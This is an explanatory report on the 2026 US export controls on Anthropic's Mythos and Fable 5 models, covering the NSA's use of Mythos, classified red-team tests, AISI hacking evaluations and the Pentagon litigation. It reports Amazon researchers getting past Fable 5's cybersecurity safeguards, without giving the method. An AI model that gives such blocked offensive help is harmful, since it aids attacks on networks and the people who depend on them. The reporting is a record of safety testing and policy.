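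Anthropic engineers were reportedly working inside the NSA. The order did not restrict who could work on Mythos Preview, the older model, so it gave the company no clear legal reason to stop helping with it. If the engineers did leave or cut back their help, the NSA could have kept running its copy but would have had to solve more problems by itself.

The effect of the loss depends on how the NSA was using Mythos. Defense One wrote only that the loss could disrupt at least some of the agency's work, and Small Wars Journal noted that it was unconfirmed how much the NSA used Mythos in operations, including whether it used the model in offensive missions. Staff who lost every version would have had trouble finding a replacement for classified work. In late May, the newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia chips that the classified networks lacked, and OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did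 not cover the NSA.

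## Why did the administration impose the limits?

The only reason Lutnick gave for the order in his letter was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Officials told journalists anonymously that they had already begun to doubt Anthropic's choice of partners for Mythos when Amazon warned them that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. They said they thought Anthropic did not take the warning seriously. Anthropic replied that the government had overreacted to a minor finding.

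The letter contains little explanation for the limits. Bloomberg reported, in a story reprinted by News Times, that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions beyond citing the law, so the military-intelligence risk that Reuters found in the letter may be little more than the wording of the rule. In August, a group of senators still called the national security concern "undisclosed" in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026).

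### The dispute over who could have Mythos

In the spring, when about 50 organisations had the preview version of Mythos, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to add roughly 70 more, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tangermann's *The White House Suddenly Seems Pretty Terrified of Anthropic*. Officials cited security, and one of the Journal's sources said more users would also take up computing capacity that the government needed. Anthropic denied the claim about capacity.

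According to a Washington Post account retold in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Anthropic later gave the government a list of 111 organisations it wanted to add, many of them abroad. The administration approved the list, and the company then told officials that it had added about 50 more. The two groups total about 160, close to the 150 or so new Glasswing members that Anthropic announced on June 2. Anthropic took several days to name the extra organisations, and officials began to consider export controls during that delay, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*.

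One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials believed had ties to China. WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* identified it as SK Telecom, the country's largest wireless carrier and an investor in Anthropic. SK Telecom denied having any ties to China. Its annual report shows that in 2024 it earned only about $1.9 million in China and employed seven people there. It once had much closer links, including a stake of about 6.6% in the state-owned operator China Unicom, which it sold in 2009. Other companies in its parent group still do a lot of business in China. The public evidence against SK Telecom is thin, though officials may have had intelligence they did not share.

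Anthropic cut off SK Telecom when the White House asked. WIRED's sources said the government did not threaten export controls at the time, but the White House told Axios it did (*Axios' They screwed us (2026)*). Either way, the episode damaged trust because officials had approved one list and then learned of a longer one.

The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic launched Fable 5. If so, the agency asked for the kind of measure that later cut some of its own staff off from the model. It may not have expected a limit on foreigners to have that effect.

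The Post relied on two anonymous White House officials, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* noted that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the newspaper. The Post's story traces the order to events before Amazon's warning, which is convenient for Amazon. But WIRED had its own sources for the dispute over SK Telecom, so that part of the account does not depend on the Post.

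On June 13, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti's source did not identify the group or explain how it got in. Two weeks later, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Semafor, 2026) described the same concern as one about partners too close to China, and mentioned the South Korean company SK Telecom. The "group" was therefore probably SK Telecom rather than hackers. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the order.

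### Amazon's warning

The immediate trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to give cybersecurity help that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11, two days after the launch. Herrera and Nolan's sources said that Jassy had mentioned the report on a White House call about something else, and that officials sent him to Bessent. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) has a different account from a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

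Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to hurt the company. But it also sells competing models, and Roytburg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that some analysts suspected Amazon did not mind seeing Anthropic stumble. There is no direct evidence that this was Jassy's motive. Amazon had told Anthropic about the problem, and Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies called officials with concerns, but it did not name them or describe what they had found.

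It is unclear how thoroughly the government checked Amazon's findings before it acted. A White House official told Politico that officials had consulted the NSA about them and felt they had "proof". At the July hearing, Kessler, the head of BIS, said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported. He would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns.

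Kessler's explanation is the only one that an official gave on the record, but the timing makes it hard to accept in full. Lutnick sent his letter about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, which left little time for new tests. The government had tested Fable 5 before the launch, so Kessler may have meant those tests. If so, he did not explain why officials allowed the launch and then changed their minds three days later.

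### What happened on June 12?

Bessent, Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials met on Friday morning to discuss the model, according to Politico. Officials then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily while the two sides fixed the problem. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but did not agree to the withdrawal. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A senior White House official described the export controls as a last resort after hours of "begging".

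People close to Anthropic described an ultimatum. One told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. That deadline would have passed at 2:30 p.m., almost three hours before the letter arrived, so the 90 minutes that lawyers at Spencer Fane mention probably ran from the phone call rather than the letter.

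In both accounts, officials wanted the model offline and Amodei did not agree. The accounts differ on whether officials offered to work with him and told him enough to judge the danger. The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on June 18 asked whether the government had requested a voluntary pause and given Anthropic the facts behind its concern (Representative Liccardo's office, 2026).

The administration's main complaint was about Anthropic's attitude. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Anthropic's response baffled officials because Amodei had compared the dangers of his technology to those of a nuclear bomb. "They screwed us," an administration official told Axios, speaking for colleagues who had wanted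 to give the company another chance. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

An account from July suggests that officials wanted a complete shutdown. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official said that Lutnick was acting on President Trump's instructions. When Amodei received the letter, he realised that Anthropic would have to take the models offline and called Lutnick back. Lutnick replied that taking them offline was the goal. If the official is right, the loss of access for Americans was part of the plan, even though the letter restricted only foreigners. The export control would then have been a quick way to take a product off the market, which would help explain why the legal grounds fit so poorly. The official did not mention whether anyone had considered the government's own users, such as the NSA.

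### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded publicly that evening. It had reviewed a demonstration of the bypass, which turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a bypass. Anthropic did not think any developer could yet build a model that resists every jailbreak. It had designed Fable 5's safeguards to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and relied on monitoring to catch the rest. The company argued that new releases would stop across the industry if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak.

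Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but some outside experts agreed with the company. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to the report, and that the model had given the kind of help that defenders need.

The dispute is largely about what the demonstration proved. Anthropic judged the bypass by the flaws it had uncovered, while officials worried about what else it might unlock. GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, which suggests that the demonstration itself did little harm, but this doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is as dangerous as the model behind Fable 5 would be without safeguards. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, but nobody has published evidence that Amazon's technique unlocked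 the model's full abilities.

Amazon's warning also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had no cybersecurity safeguards to bypass. The model's safety depended on Anthropic giving it to the right organisations, and officials had come to doubt that Anthropic would do so after the dispute over SK Telecom. That dispute is probably the better explanation, although officials may have listed Mythos 5 and Fable 5 together because they run on the same underlying model. Lutnick's second letter fits the SK Telecom explanation. He let named organisations use Mythos 5 again after a review of "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, and left Fable 5 restricted.

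### The experts' open letter

On June 14, a group of cybersecurity experts led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SC Media reported. They did not consider what the jailbreak allowed to be an offensive capability, and said people could get similar results from GPT-5.5, older Anthropic models and Kimi, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In their view, the order took good tools away from defenders while attackers could keep using others.

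Reports differ widely on how many people signed the letter. Defense One (2026) reported more than 30 and dated the letter to Monday. Turner's *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders* reported more than 50, and the Reuters story that Dawn carried reported more than 80. AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions on Anthropic* (2026) reported more than 100, and PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported more than 120. People probably kept adding their names after publication.

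The letter is good evidence that many specialists thought the order would do more harm than good, but weaker evidence about the models themselves. Its claim that Mythos was "not uniquely good" at exploiting flaws is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own Firefox experiment, in which Mythos Preview did far better than its predecessor. The signatories' claims about the particular jailbreak were better supported.

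### Did the NSA's tests prompt the order?

Some news sites offered a simpler explanation, that the government was alarmed because Mythos had broken into the NSA's classified systems. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached 'almost all' NSA classified systems* presented the red-team results as the "missing context" for the order and dated the test to June 11, the day before the order. But June 11 was the day Senator Warner spoke about the test at a hearing, and the article gives no other evidence that the test took place then. Chomsky also wrote in *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* that the Commerce Department had acted in response to the tests.

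The officials quoted on the reasons for the order talked about Amazon, SK Telecom and Anthropic's attitude, and none of them mentioned the tests. The red teams had also probably done most of their work with Mythos Preview, which Lutnick did not name in his order. If their results had caused the alarm, he would have had good reason to restrict that model too.

The government also reportedly let Anthropic launch Fable 5. One source close to the company told Axios that officials had not objected, while another told Reuters that the company had received approval. Anthropic claims it had "explicit approval". No official has publicly confirmed this, but Politico reported that the administration had reviewed the model. If anyone in the government already knew the test results by then, the results were not enough to stop the launch.

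The tests may still have made officials more nervous, though there is no sign that they set off the order. On June 12, an administration official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. An official who knew what the red teams had found would have had good reason to say this. The NSA's reported push for export controls before the launch also fits this explanation. If the order was meant to protect government systems, it partly worked against that aim, because the NSA's red teams lost a tool they had been using to find the weak points.

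### Was it a continuation of the quarrel with Anthropic?

Many critics thought the order had more to do with politics than security. *Donald Trump's blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026), an editorial in The Economist, suggested that the government may simply have wanted to punish the company. The digital-rights group EFF saw the order as an escalation of the administration's "war on Anthropic". *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

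There is some evidence for the critics' view. Two days after the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted on X that his department had thrown Anthropic out "forever" and that each passing day proved it right. Officials also complained to Axios that Anthropic had enlisted a cybersecurity expert they considered a "radical Democrat", though the expert's politics have no bearing on whether the safeguards worked. They also threatened the company with criminal penalties over a type of weakness that experts say all models share.

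David Sacks, a White House adviser who had often attacked Anthropic, denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, and a White House official told Axios that the two matters were completely unrelated. These denials are weak evidence by themselves, but the involvement of Bessent and Wiles supports them. Both had worked to repair relations with Anthropic after the Pentagon blacklisted it, and Wiles had authorised the NSA to keep using one of its models, so neither had an obvious reason to restart the fight. If officials had wanted to punish Anthropic, they could also have objected to Fable 5 when they had the chance before its launch.

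The administration's treatment of OpenAI is further evidence that it was worried about powerful models in general. On June 26, OpenAI held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave the model only to a short list of approved partners. But Fortune (2026) warned against equating the two cases, because Anthropic had a much rougher time. OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received a legal order after hundreds of millions of people had gained access to its model. Timing explains part of that difference, since a company can delay a release more easily than it can undo one. The old quarrel with Anthropic probably did not cause the order, but it may have made officials quicker to read Amodei's objections as defiance and less willing to give him the time he asked for.

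## What had the NSA's tests with Mythos shown?

Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing on June 11 that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Anonymous officials later gave more cautious accounts. The best-supported version is that the model found vulnerabilities in classified government systems within hours during an authorised test. Nobody has published the results, so the public does not know how many systems the testers examined, how serious the flaws were or whether Mythos used any of them to break in.

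### How the remark spread

Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, so he was well placed to hear about a classified test. But he spoke about it at a Banking Committee hearing on AI and the economy. The hearing notice, the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, one from a technology industry group, three from policy institutes, and none from the NSA.

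Warner mentioned the test to argue that the government should make developers submit powerful models for testing before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). About a week earlier, he had told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a purely voluntary system would put the banks and national security at risk, FedScoop reported. He therefore had a reason to choose the most striking version of what Rudd had told him, though that doesn't mean he exaggerated.

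The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* quoted the remark in a passage comparing AI with encryption, whose spread the United States had once tried to restrict. The article did not mention that Warner was talking about an authorised test. It came out on June 14. About a week later, according to Tom's Hardware, the quotation went viral as a claim that Mythos had hacked the NSA.

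Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, replied on X that it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result "surely" depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, Straight Arrow News reported. Joshi was guessing, but Tom's Hardware presented his guess as a description of the test. It also wrote that the other tools were defensive and the conditions simulated, though none of the officials quoted on the test has said either.

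### What the officials said

The US official who told Joshi that Warner had misunderstood Rudd may also have explained what Rudd really said, but Defense One's summary of Joshi's post does not include that explanation.

An official told AP on June 23 that Anthropic had worked with American intelligence agencies on the tests, and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

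This account supports Warner on speed but leaves open whether Mythos broke in at all, because the official only cautioned against assuming that it had done so within hours. Nobody else has said that the problem affected "almost all" classified systems. It is also unclear whose systems Warner meant by "our". Tom's Hardware and Chomsky took him to mean the NSA's own, while AP's official spoke of US government systems, which could include other agencies' networks.

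Even a long list of vulnerabilities in a classified network could consist mostly of bugs that an attacker would struggle to use.

Neither source was neutral. Warner wanted stricter rules, and the official, who spoke after the quotation had gone viral, had a reason to reassure people that classified networks were secure. Rudd could settle the matter, but the NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment to AP.

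### What could such a test show?

The NSA's classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so a hacker abroad cannot send them a malicious request directly. The red teams probably started inside those networks or with copies of their software, so they could skip getting in, which is normally the hardest part of attacking an isolated network. A real attacker might need an employee willing to help, or a supplier whose equipment they could tamper with.

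The results could still be worrying. An intruder who got past the isolation, or an employee with limited access, might be able to use flaws inside the network to move from one machine to the next and reach secrets stored elsewhere. By starting a test inside the network, the agency can learn how far such a person could get and which flaws to fix.

The tests cannot show how likely an outsider is to get in. They also reveal little about Mythos's skill without more detail about the conditions. Public accounts do not say whether anyone was watching for the intrusion, whether the testers gave the model source code or passwords, or how much they helped it. Some of the flaws may already have been known. Warner's contrast between weeks and hours suggests a comparison with human testers, but no report mentions a human team that tried the same systems. If the networks contained a lot of old, unpatched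 software, a weaker model might have found many of the same problems.

### Which version did the NSA test?

News outlets disagree about which Mythos model the NSA tested. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* named Mythos Preview, while Chomsky named Mythos 5. Mythos Preview is much more likely, because Mythos 5 had been out for only two days when Warner spoke. In that time the NSA would have had to set up the model, run the tests and report the results to Rudd, and Rudd would have had to brief Warner.

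The official cited by AP said the classified tests took place through Project Glasswing, whose members used Mythos Preview until June 9. Some officials may still have had Mythos 5 before its launch, since the government helped to test Fable 5's safeguards.

In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview that did better than the one from April. The NSA could have used either version.

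### What have published tests measured?

The most useful public measurements come from AISI, a government body that tests advanced models and describes its methods. Its April results are in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Some of the tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests specific skills in isolation, and a real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines.

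To test a longer attack, the institute built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and would take people an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to do even better with more.

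Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on technology that controls industrial equipment. It got stuck in the network's ordinary computer systems, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack the industrial equipment.

The newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, according to Shah. With so few attempts, some of the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. A model with a 45% chance of success on each attempt would succeed three times or fewer in about a quarter of such tests, and six times or more in another quarter. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of progress because no model had completed that simulation before.

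The model started these simulations with access to the network, an important feature they probably share with the NSA's tests. But the simulations had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real networks often have. The model also faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

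Classified networks are presumably better defended than AISI's simulations. If Mythos broke into almost all of the classified networks within hours, it did something much harder than anything AISI had measured. The claim that it found some vulnerabilities within hours is much easier to believe.

Anthropic's own experiments, such as the one with Firefox, mostly tested the model on individual programs. Fortune (2026) reported that Mythos created an exploit on its first attempt 83% of the time. That rate depends on which flaws the testers chose, so it is not directly comparable with AISI's 73%.

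Companies also used Mythos on their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, International Business Times UK reported. These results are good evidence that Mythos helps people check their own code, but weaker evidence about how quickly an attacker could take over somebody else's network.

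### What can models do now?

Anthropic has since replaced Mythos Preview with newer models, so the spring measurements probably understate what the best models can do now. In April, AISI wrote that simulations without defences would become so easy that they would no longer reveal differences between the most capable models. It planned to build harder simulations with active monitoring and people or systems responding to the attack in real time.

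Other companies' models have also become a practical concern. By August, ExecutiveGov was reporting a breach involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. It happened while OpenAI was testing how well its own models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, called the breach a "watershed moment" and compared it to the Morris worm, which disrupted thousands of computers in 1988. He said language models could now understand programs and networks well enough to identify flaws an attacker could use.

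### What did defenders lose?

On June 22, a few days after some NSA analysts heard that they would lose Mythos, one of the best tools for cyber defence, the leaders of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies published a joint warning. David Imbordino, the NSA's cybersecurity director, was one of the signatories. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicted that the most advanced models would transform both attack and defence within months. It said that adversaries were already using AI to move faster and that "Defenders must do the same." AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, so organisations needed to install security updates faster and deal with systems that no longer received them.

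CyberScoop reported that the agencies expected advanced hacking abilities to become broadly available to the public within the year. That goes further than the statement, in which the agencies predicted how capable the models would become but not who would be able to use them.

If the agencies were right about the timing, the NSA's red teams mainly lost time. Each week without Mythos shortened the head start that Project Glasswing was meant to give them. The harm may have been small at first, because the teams could still work on flaws they had already found, especially if the NSA had a backlog to check and fix, as other Glasswing members did.

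America's allies lost time as well. Many had spent months arranging access to Mythos for government departments, banks and companies, The Economist reported.

Some officials and experts doubted that any single model was so important. In May, before the NSA lost access, Pentagon officials told Breaking Defense that OpenAI, Google and xAI would release models with similar abilities within a year or so. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, expected something better than Mythos within six months. These forecasts were a reason not to depend on Anthropic in the long run, but models not yet released could not help a red team in June.

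The experts who signed the open letter in June thought other models were already good enough for much of the work. Many of them regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security audits and training, according to AP. AISI's results partly support this view. Opus 4.6 got through half of The Last Ones on average, so it could have done much of the work, but it never completed the whole attack. GPT-5.5, one of the alternatives the experts named, also did worse than the newer version of Mythos Preview in AISI's May tests.

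Weaker models could have been enough if the red teams wanted to find individual flaws for others to fix, because they could have run several models and checked the results themselves. To find out whether an intruder could combine those flaws to take over a network, they would have needed a model that could complete the attack, or human experts to finish it. AISI's estimate of 20 hours for The Last Ones gives a rough idea of how much expert time that could take, even on a small, undefended network.

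## Why was the NSA using a company the Pentagon had blacklisted?

The NSA kept using Anthropic's technology because White House chief of staff Susie Wiles authorised it to, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Officials' explanation was that the government's classified networks lacked the chips that the newest versions of ChatGPT needed, while Mythos could run on older ones. The NSA was also willing to accept limits on surveillance that the Pentagon had refused.

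### What did the Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about?

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, mostly without trouble. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, recounted this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

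In autumn 2025, officials discussing a new use of Claude on the Pentagon platform GenAI.mil told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

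Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including non-defence work.

The Pentagon mainly argued that the government should decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, made the security case in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's red lines.

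Michael's main example was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the appeals ruling by the small news site Bot Mutiny, media reports in the court record linked the operation to the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

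Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. It also thought that AI made possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. If that is right, a promise to use Claude only lawfully gives Americans less protection than it seems to. Amodei denied wanting a say over particular operations and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. PBS NewsHour reported that Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, called the company's red lines "reasonable".

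The Pentagon had a fair reason not to depend on a supplier that might refuse some of its work. But it could have bought AI elsewhere without declaring Anthropic a security risk, and much of the litigation is about why it made that declaration.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, so courts have been able to reach opposite results. One is section 3252 of the laws governing the military, which lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 Act, so Anthropic filed one case there and another in California, both on March 9.

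| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Spring ruling | March 26: judge blocks the designation for the time being | April 8: judges refuse to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: judge strikes the designation down | September 25: judges uphold the designation, 2–1 |

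Lin's March order also blocked Trump's instruction to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors, but it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. Two weeks later, the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the order, which The Volokh Conspiracy reproduced in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms.

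The California order temporarily freed civilian agencies from Trump's ban, but the Pentagon's own exclusion of Anthropic remained in force. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the order alone did not allow it to use Mythos.

### How did the NSA come to use Mythos?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, a day before the D.C. Circuit's refusal. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On April 17, Amodei met Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to discuss the government's use of the model. Sources told Axios that the next steps would probably involve departments other than the Pentagon.

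Two days later, Axios reported that the NSA already had Mythos. One of its two sources said the model was also being used more widely within the Defense Department, so the NSA may not have been the only exception.

*Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) says the NSA first used Mythos on its own systems, then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's. In early June, the Financial Times reported that the agency was exploring offensive operations with Mythos. According to Curry's summary of that report, the Anthropic engineers inside the agency were showing officials how to use the model and building custom applications. It was unclear whether the NSA had used Mythos in a live operation.

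Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive work. The company had objected to autonomous killing and mass surveillance of Americans, and helping the NSA hack foreign targets did not conflict with either objection.

It is less clear how the NSA could use Mythos under the Pentagon's rules. In early March, the department's chief information officer had given its offices 180 days, until about the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. But that period seems meant for replacing old tools rather than adopting new ones. The designations covered the department's purchases, so the NSA's first use of Mythos, which it had received through Project Glasswing, might have fallen outside them. However, the chief information officer had ordered Anthropic's products off all the department's systems and networks, regardless of how it had acquired them.

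Wiles's authorisation therefore probably mattered most. The officials who disclosed it described it as a way around a chip shortage but did not explain its legal basis. The Pentagon continued its campaign against Anthropic despite the authorisation. On June 3, at about the time the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic engineers were working with the NSA, Hegseth refused the company's request to reconsider the designation.

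### The chip shortage

The missing chip was Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, which requires a data centre with liquid cooling and an enormous supply of electricity. The NSA, the CIA and other agencies on classified networks did not have enough of these data centres, according to the New York Times story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years, before officials understood how much computing power new models would need.

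A commercial cloud company cannot simply lend such agencies its spare machines, because the classified cloud runs in separate buildings with stricter security, and companies cannot quickly convert an ordinary data centre for secret work. The agencies could do some of the work on their unclassified networks, but former intelligence officials warned that this might expose secrets.

Mythos ran more efficiently on the new chips but also worked on the previous generation. This made it more useful to the NSA than comparing the models' abilities would suggest, because even an excellent rival was of little use on a network that could not run it. The agencies also wanted AI for intelligence analysis, not just hacking. It had helped them sift large amounts of intelligence and find intercepted communications that analysts had overlooked.

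The White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to deal with the shortage, though Congress still had to agree. The administration was also moving $800 million from other uses to buy computing capacity sooner. The new data centres would still take time to build, so the NSA could not expect to run the newest ChatGPT soon.

The newspaper attributed all this to unnamed current and former officials. Anyone seeking $9 billion has a reason to stress how badly the agencies need it, and the White House would not discuss the shortage. But the explanation is plausible. Unlike the quality of Mythos alone, it accounts for why Wiles made an exception for a blacklisted company instead of telling the NSA to use OpenAI, whose Pentagon contract did not cover the agency anyway.

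### What was in the classified contract?

Officials said the contract that Anthropic and the government were finalising in late May would bar using the model on Americans' data. It did not contain the phrase "any lawful use", which the Pentagon had demanded.

The White House was thus prepared to accept a limit much like one that had led the Pentagon to punish the company. Officials explained that the law already forbids the NSA to gather intelligence inside the United States and restricts what it can collect on Americans abroad, so a contractual ban would restrict it little further. The Pentagon had objected partly on principle, because Hegseth did not want any supplier setting conditions beyond the law.

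The ban could still be hard to apply. A foreign target may exchange messages with people in the United States, so intercepts can include Americans' words that nobody meant to collect. The contract's wording, which is secret, would determine whether "Americans' data" covers such messages.

White House officials wanted the contract to become a model for other AI companies, and intelligence officials hoped it would lead to a deal between the NSA and OpenAI. The Pentagon, by contrast, announced agreements in May with several large technology companies that accepted "any lawful use" and could put their AI on classified networks. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that he had many other suppliers, and had promised a move to a "more patriotic service".

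The contract was probably still unfinished when the NSA lost Mythos 5 in June, because the US official cited by Defense One attributed the red teams' authority to Glasswing rather than a contract. In her August ruling, Lin wrote that the government was still discussing collaboration on Mythos in "an array of sensitive contexts". Those talks could have included the NSA's contract. The two sides could also have signed it without announcing it, since the contract is classified.

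### The California ruling in August

On August 27, Lin struck down the section 3252 designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. She also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She rejected some of Anthropic's claims, including that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

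Lin found no basis for Michael's most alarming claim. Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it cannot change or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems. It also cannot see what the military asks the model. To change how Claude behaves there, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it.

The government's argument shifted during the case. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic might interfere during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the danger of updates, and by the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that the company could hide something harmful in a future version. That claim is harder to disprove, because nobody can fully inspect how a large AI model works, but this is true of every supplier's models. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier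 than the others', so its argument came to rest on the claim that it could not trust the company.

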